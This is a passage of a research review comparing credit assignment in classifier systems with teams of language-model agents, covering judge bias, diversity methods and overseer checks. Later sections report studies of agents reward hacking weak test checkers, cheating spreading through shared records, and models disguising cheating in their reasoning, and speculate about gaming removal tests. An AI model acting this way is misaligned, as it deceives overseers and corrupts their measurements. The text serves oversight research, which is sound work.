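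Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of this trend, and it's still unclear what does.

Claims about open-ended answers are harder to assess. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported two main clusters, rivers and weavers, as evidence of an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, with many rarer comparisons. The answers were heavily concentrated, but not in two clusters, and time was one of the least varied of 12 topics.

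The original study counted two answers as convergent if their text similarity exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas also passed this threshold, because both answers responded to the same prompt. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Without a comparison group of people answering the same prompts, it isn't clear how unusual that is.

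### What similarity does to AI judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another. If the grading model would have made the same mistake, it is likely to mark the wrong answer as right.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the graded model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41 per cent). These results are correlational, and proving that similarity causes the bias would require making a model less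 similar to its judge without changing how capable it is.

In 12 pairs of models, the stronger model gained more from training on the weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes, though this relationship was much weaker after adjusting for the gap in their accuracy.

A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics:

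effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391). At the same correlation, 100 judges would be equivalent to only 2.5. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent, while nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent.

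Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be consistent readings of ambiguous sentences. Even so, unanimous verdicts were right only 91 per cent of the time, which is a reason not to treat a unanimous panel as near-certain.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found almost the same figure in a different task, labelling products for online shops. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although this panel did beat every individual judge. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving an existing model a new prompt.

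### Ways to keep policies different

Methods for preserving variety among learned policies resemble the niching methods of classifier systems, but define the niche differently:

| Method | What plays the part of the niche | Closest method in a classifier system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data or roles | Each model's own training data or job | LS-2's separate selection for each class |
| Rewards for difference | A group of attempts that use the same strategy | Fitness sharing |
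| Leagues of opponents | The opponents that a policy learns to beat | Antibodies that compete to match different antigens |
| Archives | A grid cell that the designer defines | A cap on the copies of a rule, here set at one |

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, give each copy of a model its own data and one of two roles:

1. Three generators answer a question, and three critics revise the answers after reading a summary of the others' responses.
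2. A majority vote on the final answers decides which answer counts as right.
3. Each generator trains only on its own first answers that match the vote.
4. Each critic trains on its own revisions that end at the voted answer, including some that began with a wrong one.

On a set of maths problems, five rounds of this raised the accuracy of Phi-3, a small model, from 58.8 per cent after the first round to 66.0. A single model trained on its own answers stopped improving after one round and then got worse. Results after one round help to separate the effects of data and roles. Accuracy is in per cent, with a standard error of about 2 points:

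| Model | Full method | Separate generators without trained critics | Copies of one trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Phi-3 | 58.8 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Mistral | 22.5 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| LLaMA-3 | 57.4 | 50.5 | 52.4 |

Without critics, generators with separate data did no better than copies of one model, which suggests the roles mattered more than the separate data. Separate data might still help in later rounds, when the single model began to decline. The vote is also a weakness, because if most generators make the same mistake, every generator trains on it.

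Separate weights for each role can also help, but the benefit takes time to appear. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared a shared adapter with separate ones for a searcher and a writer. The shared adapter learned slightly faster at first, but the separate ones later overtook it. Part of the problem with sharing may be that some roles dominate the network's updates. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026), rebalancing the roles' influence let a shared policy reach 90 per cent of a common gain in 136 steps instead of 281.

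Rewards for difference work within a single model. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, sample eight attempts at a problem and have a larger model group them by strategy. They then divide each attempt's GRPO score by the size of its group, raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 1, an invented set of eight attempts would score as follows:

| Strategy and result | Attempts | Ordinary score | Score after division |
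|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, right | 5 | +0.58 | +0.10 |
| Formula, wrong | 1 | −1.73 | −0.29 |
| Factoring, right | 1 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Drawing a graph, wrong | 1 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The right answer by factoring gets six times the credit of each right answer by formula. The credit rule also divides penalties, so the failed attempt by graphing loses six times as much as the failed attempt by the common method. This guards against strategies that are merely unusual, but it could also drive out a good strategy that fails the first time the model tries it.

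Hu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems and averaged its success rate over every limit from 1 to 64 attempts. The average was 13.1 per cent before training, 11.6 per cent after training with ordinary GRPO and 16.0 per cent after training with their method. On medical cases, their method beat GRPO by only 0.4 points.

The result depends on whether the judge can recognise a real difference in strategy. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion" in models that write their own training questions. The questions may look different but test the same skill, or each batch may be varied but repeat earlier batches. Measures of variety can also give conflicting results. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* reports tests of Qwen2.5 on AMC problems in which a method called R1-Zero-Div scored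 higher than GRPO on one measure (1.00 to 0.52) but lower on another (0.25 to 0.47).

Leagues of opponents are used in competitive games, where a policy that trains only against its latest copy can forget how to beat a strategy that the copy no longer uses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents play against themselves and all earlier versions in the population, main exploiters train to beat the main agents, and league exploiters train against all earlier agents. When an exploiter finds a weakness, it puts pressure on the main agents to fix it.

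Designers choose how much of this variety a policy faces. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew three-quarters of its racing policy's opponents from the policy's own earlier versions and the rest from a fixed pool of 20 others.

The choice of training recipe affects which skills survive. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) used several recipes to train 20 agents for a card game. Agents from the recipe that played mostly against fixed opponents beat a rule-based player in 97.3 per cent of games, but their average rank was 17.7 when the 20 agents played one another. Agents from another recipe beat the rule-based player in 93.2 per cent of games and had an average rank of 5.4.

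Archives keep the best example of each kind. *DéjàQ* (2026) explains the standard method, MAP-Elites, and uses it to evolve maths questions for training:

1. The designer chooses some features and divides their possible values into a grid.
2. The program picks an item from the archive, alters the copy and finds the grid cell that matches its features.
3. The new item enters if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the item already there.

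*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, sorts designs for what an agent observes and how it earns reward into a grid by the size of the observation and the complexity of the reward.

A full grid can still hold little variety. *LEVI* (2026) evolved scheduling programs and grouped the archived ones into five families. With poorly chosen features, 77 per cent of the programs for one task belonged to two families, and the best program scored 49.3. With better features, the programs were spread across four families, and a program in one of them scored 50.4. On another task, every archived program came from a single family, whichever features were used.

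### Whether protection keeps useless policies

In classifier systems, protecting variety also protected useless members, such as LS-2's lists that always named the same class. The clearest parallel in learned policies comes from cooperative games. Some methods look for different ways of cooperating by training each policy to do well with a copy of itself and badly with the other policies. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) explains that a policy can meet this goal by using a "handshake", an early move that reveals whether its partner is a copy, and sabotaging the game if it isn't. Two policies may cooperate in much the same way after the handshake, but the method counts them as different because they score badly together.

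*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reproduces this self-sabotage in a small game and offers a fix that lets a policy do worse with others only if the change also helps its own score. The fix found the intended pair of strategies where earlier fixes failed.

The same lesson applies, in milder form, to teams of ready-made language models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that variety improved the combined answer when the members were equally good. But searching for variety tended to bring in weaker models, and combining several answers from the best single model often worked better than mixing models. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) tested adding members from other tasks' archives and concluded that variety helps only if it relates to the skills needed for the current task.

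Members that look useless may also be worth keeping. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has a language model write game strategies in response to a population of opponents. The method gives weak opponents little weight, and dropping them might leave only one opponent to show the language model. The new strategy could then beat that opponent and fail against others, so the paper recommends always showing the top five opponents.

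These results show that a measure of diversity can reward pointless differences and that a search for variety can admit weaker members. They don't show the more serious harm seen in classifier systems, where useless rules took the places of necessary ones. Some methods would limit that harm by design. In an archive divided into cells, for example, a useless item holds only its own cell, so it can't displace a good item elsewhere, though it wastes computation whenever the program picks it as a parent.

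A direct test would train the same team with and without protection for diversity, then remove one member at a time and measure how the team's score changes. No such experiment seems to exist yet for language-model teams with a shared reward, so applying this part of the lesson to them is still an inference from classifier systems.

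## What overseers can check in a population of policies

A supervisor who sees only a team's rewards can't tell which policies contributed, because under a shared reward they all have the same record. Logs show what each policy wrote and when, so the supervisor can spot a policy that returns blanks, but not one that writes long, plausible messages its teammates don't need. Logs often don't show that something went wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports tests in which about 75 per cent of failures in language-model teams were silent, meaning that the run finished without an error message and only someone who inspected the output could see the mistake.

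Classifier systems had the same limitation, because they never compared runs with and without an idle rule. Overseers can make that comparison for policies, and the other classifier failures suggest three more checks. No study seems to have tested all four checks together, but experiments with language models are relevant to each.

### Removing or replacing a policy

The most direct check compares a policy's reward, or the amount of work it gets, with what the team loses without it:

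1. Draw a random sample of the tasks the team normally receives.
2. Run the full team on them and record the final results.
3. Run the team again with one policy replaced by a fixed message, an untrained copy of the same model or a cheaper model.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

Replacing a policy with a fixed message tests whether the team needs anyone in that role, while replacing it with an untrained copy tests whether training taught the policy anything useful. A fixed message can also exaggerate the policy's contribution, since teammates that have always received real messages may fail only because the input is unfamiliar.

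If removing a policy lowers the team's success rate from 80 to 70 per cent, an overseer needs about 150 runs with the policy and 150 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Testing each policy in a team of ten this way takes 1,650 runs, including 150 of the full team. Removing every pair as well would take another 6,750, but without those runs the overseer would miss policies that can each do the other's job.

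Replaying saved runs takes less computation. The program restores a run to the point just before a policy acted, changes that action and lets the agents continue. But agents sometimes succeed on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare each repair with a placebo:

effect of a repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after replaying the original action

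In one test, single agents did office work for a simulated shop, such as issuing refunds. Replaying an agent's own action at a random step of a failed run, as a placebo, led to success 27.7 per cent of the time. Without the placebo, an overseer would have credited those successes to the proposed correction. In one case, a model's correction led to no successes in five tries, while the original action led to three.

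Replay also requires the program to reproduce the earlier steps exactly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that replay did this in 70 of 94 coding runs. Most of the others printed values that change with each run, such as random tokens.

Even a careful removal test can miss a policy that helps only after many tasks, such as one that keeps notes for later use. The test could also miss Holland's going-home rule, because removing it for one trip might change nothing.

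### Comparing internal scores with final results

Many teams score actions before the final result is known, for example with a judge's mark for each step or a pass on an automatic test. These scores can be too high, as in Grefenstette's ten-state example, where rule R4 had a strength of 644 although it always led to a loss. To look for this error in policies, an overseer can group each policy's actions by internal score and check whether the high-scoring actions succeed more often on a measure not used in training.

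Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, show why the second measure has to be separate. They trained coding models against an automatic checker that a program could fool without solving the task, and used a stricter checker only for auditing. When the instructions described the loopholes, the pass rate on the first checker rose during training while the rate on the second stayed near zero, so anyone who saw only the first rate would have concluded that the models were learning to program.

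They also found that misplaced credit brought an agent more work. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks, chose among four coders using their past submissions and their records on the weak checker. Several orchestrator models picked the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same model put in its place. This closely resembles the classifier failure, because in both cases an agent whose credit exceeds its contribution gets more chances to act.

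Counting mistakes during a run is a weaker check. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, used a language model to look for local errors in 1,828 runs by several kinds of agent team. It found them in 54.3 per cent of successful runs and 75.2 per cent of failed ones. From their counts, 23 per cent of runs without a detected error succeeded, compared with 11 per cent of runs with one. Runs without a detected error were therefore roughly twice as likely to succeed, but most still failed. These percentages wouldn't apply to a typical team, because most of the runs studied had failed and the systems differed greatly.

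Huang and colleagues tested whether the errors mattered by restoring runs to the point of an error and either correcting it or leaving it alone. In four of seven test settings, correcting the error rescued between 23 and 46 percentage points more of the failed runs than leaving it alone. The other three settings showed no clear gain.

The main difficulty with this check is getting a trustworthy second measure, which may require hidden tests or expert reviewers. The check also can't show whether a policy contributed to the payoff. The rules for the robot's lamp, for example, predicted the payoff perfectly without helping to produce it.

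### Looking at each kind of task

The over-general rule "always A" earned 91 per cent of the best possible average but failed in half of its situations. An overseer can look for similar policies by sorting tasks into groups before seeing the results, then recording each policy's success rate in every group.

Overseers can usefully group tasks by difficulty. Hu and colleagues set up chains of coders in which the first was a model that cheated and each later coder saw passing programs from the one before it. Across all tasks, genuine solutions generally diluted the cheats as the chain went on. On tasks that a model normally solved no more than half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had gone, and in some it increased. An overseer who watched only the overall average would have thought cheating was dying out.

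If a situation comes up once in 200 tasks, an overseer needs about 600 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once, so the overseer has to construct examples of rare situations. Dividing tasks into many groups produces false alarms. With 40 groups and a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20, about two groups will look bad by chance. Grouping also doesn't help with situations that nobody thought to include.

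### Testing roles that are seldom needed

Like the memory rule in the letter-prediction example, a reviewer that rarely finds a serious mistake could disappear from a team if training or a developer removes whatever seems to add nothing.

An ordinary removal test would probably support the developer's mistake. Suppose the reviewer saves one run in 100, so removing it lowers the team's success rate from 90 to 89 per cent. The overseer would need about 7,500 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably.

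The test needs far fewer runs if the overseer plants errors. The overseer takes runs that succeeded, inserts a mistake the reviewer should catch, and lets the team continue with and without the reviewer. If the team recovers in 18 of 20 runs with the reviewer and in none of 20 without it, that is enough to show that the role matters. The overseer should repeat the test after each round of training and keep an earlier copy of the reviewer in case it loses the ability to catch these mistakes.

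Researchers already plant errors to study failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. Its developers kept a run only if the error made it fail. An overseer would also want the discarded runs, because in some of them the team may have recovered thanks to a good reviewer.

Existing teams seem to get little of this help. Of the 3,044 local errors that Huang and colleagues classified, teammates without a managing role repaired only 42, or 1.4 per cent. A manager stepped in for 298, and the agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it in 1,054 cases. Teammates can also remove a useful contribution. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority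 view.

Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so a reviewer could pass this test and still miss real errors. The test also covers only the roles the overseer listed.

### Tracing a failure to one agent

The checks above look for weaknesses before or across failures. After a particular failure, developers usually want to know which agent caused it.

Sometimes a failure comes from the system's design rather than from any one agent. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts examine runs from seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents and inadequate checking of results. A badly designed team may keep failing after its developers replace the agent that made the last mistake.

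Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied whether language models could find the agent responsible for a failure. They defined a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, they blamed the earliest. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failures, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

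The models then tried to reproduce those labels. Giving a model the whole log worked best for identifying the agent, while having it read the log one step at a time usually worked best for finding the step. The best methods found the right agent only 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

Part of the problem was missing information, since those logs contained what agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 new failures with complete logs and then tested what happened when they hid parts of them:

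| Study | What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Agents' outputs, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete logs and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Complete logs helped much more than reruns. These tests used models well behind today's best, so current models may do better, but disagreements about what counts as the cause would remain even with stronger models.

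Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checking agent lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the research agent is responsible, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Correcting either mistake would have been enough, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption of a single cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns steps and uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among those that interact, though its validation used artificial examples with known causes.

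A failure may also have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1 per cent of failures on the τ-bench benchmark. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0 to 87.4 per cent. Where few failures have a decisive step, the step labelled decisive is usually where the agent gave up, so a method that always names the last step can score well without reading the log.

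High replay scores are harder to get when a model must intervene at the last step. When Canale and Soulis imposed this restriction on GPT-6.1 Sol, the average effect of its repairs fell from 45.2 percentage points to 28.1. Grok 4.7 had the highest average of their 13 models, at 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. For five of the 62 failures, no model found a repair that worked.

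They also asked five models to supervise runs live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on failing runs was 30.6 points when supervising live, well below the 45.2 it achieved after the fact. It tended to intervene early by having the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat the mistake later. Three other models showed no significant difference between the two tests, so models that explain failures well aren't always worse at preventing them, but an overseer should test the two abilities separately.

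For now, tracing is more useful for finding patterns than for blaming one agent for one failure. In Zhang and colleagues' test on a team of general-purpose agents, all three methods correctly identified the agent most often responsible for failures but were often wrong about individual ones. *VERSE* (2026) similarly reports that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it occurred.

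### Cheating that spreads without training

A policy can also pick up bad behaviour by reading a teammate's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents and six commercial models.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent would fail the faulty test or report it, so an agent that passed it had almost certainly cheated. In the team conditions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

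The results below are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
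| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Agents that rarely cheated alone almost always cheated after seeing a cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record cheated. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

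The effect also carried over to new problems. When agents went on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated if their first record had shown an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if it had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

In networks of 256 agents, where each saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough for cheating to spread. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

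Cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in up to 85 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.5 almost never did when it only received examples. An overseer can't assume that a model that resists cheating in one setting will resist it in another.

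This isn't a credit failure in the classifier sense. Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so passing the test couldn't strengthen any behaviour, and the program didn't copy successful agents. The agents changed because of what they read, whereas no classifier rule could read another rule's strength.

False credit still made the imitation worse. Agents copied the same code more often when it had an "accepted" label, which came from a test that counted cheating as success. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading a sentence explaining that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

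But many agents copied rejected cheats, so the label doesn't explain everything. An agent can also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Among single agents, a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents that shared exploits through a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged behaviour that started before the agents read them.

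Overseers can also test agents with the messages and records they will see at work, a check that Vaid's results suggest but classifier systems don't. The results favour early warnings too. When agents could see one unlabelled cheater, a single warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike a rule, a policy may be able to model how it is scored. If a policy could recognise a removal test, it might work hard only during the test. It might also withhold information from its teammates so that they did badly without it, which would raise its measured contribution. Both are inferences, and no experiment seems to have shown either in a removal test.

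Hu and colleagues found evidence of a milder problem when they trained models that had learned about the checker's loopholes from earlier documents. The models' written reasoning hid or disguised their cheating in about 30 per cent of cases for two Qwen models and nearly all cases for a Llama and a Gemma model, although the training didn't reward concealment. Overseers who read a policy's reasoning therefore still need to check what its work does.

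Deleting a rule from a classifier system removes it completely, but agents in a team often share the same network weights. If all the agents have the same flaw, replacing one of them may change very little. Using a model from another family as the replacement would reveal more. Because the weights are shared, retraining one agent also changes the others, which may make every earlier measurement of contribution out of date.

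Language also lets an agent claim credit that it hasn't earned. In Hu and colleagues' chains, comments defending one kind of cheat became more common and more persuasive as the code passed from coder to coder. Most of their reviewer models accepted more cheats when shown that the code had passed the weak checker. To prevent such persuasion, Canale and Soulis delete free-text explanations from each proposed repair before applying it, so the repair can succeed only through what it does. But language can also help an overseer. Vaid's honest agents could use it to warn their teammates, whereas the rules in a classifier system had no way to report an idle neighbour.

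The case for applying the classifier lessons to policies is that both have the same measurement problem. When several contributors produce one result, their shared score can't show what would have happened without one of them, however intelligent the contributors are. The experiments with idle language-model agents, and with orchestrators that favoured a cheating coder, show that the resulting errors occur in practice.

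The argument against applying lessons from classifier systems to populations of policies is that damage spreads differently, since training normally doesn't copy or delete policies the way a classifier system copies and deletes rules. Many failures in language-model teams also have no close counterpart among rules, including misunderstood instructions, persuasive excuses and cheating learned from a teammate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that interaction can create failures that none of a team's members would show alone. Someone who relied only on the classifier literature would have no reason to inspect the shared record through which cheating spread in Vaid's experiments.

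The measurement argument is stronger than the prediction that useless policies will crowd out useful ones, because it doesn't depend on how policies learn. The prediction needs more caution, except where credit determines which agents get work or which outputs become training data. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set has lasting effects. If it does, a cheat that began as imitation could later earn credit in training.
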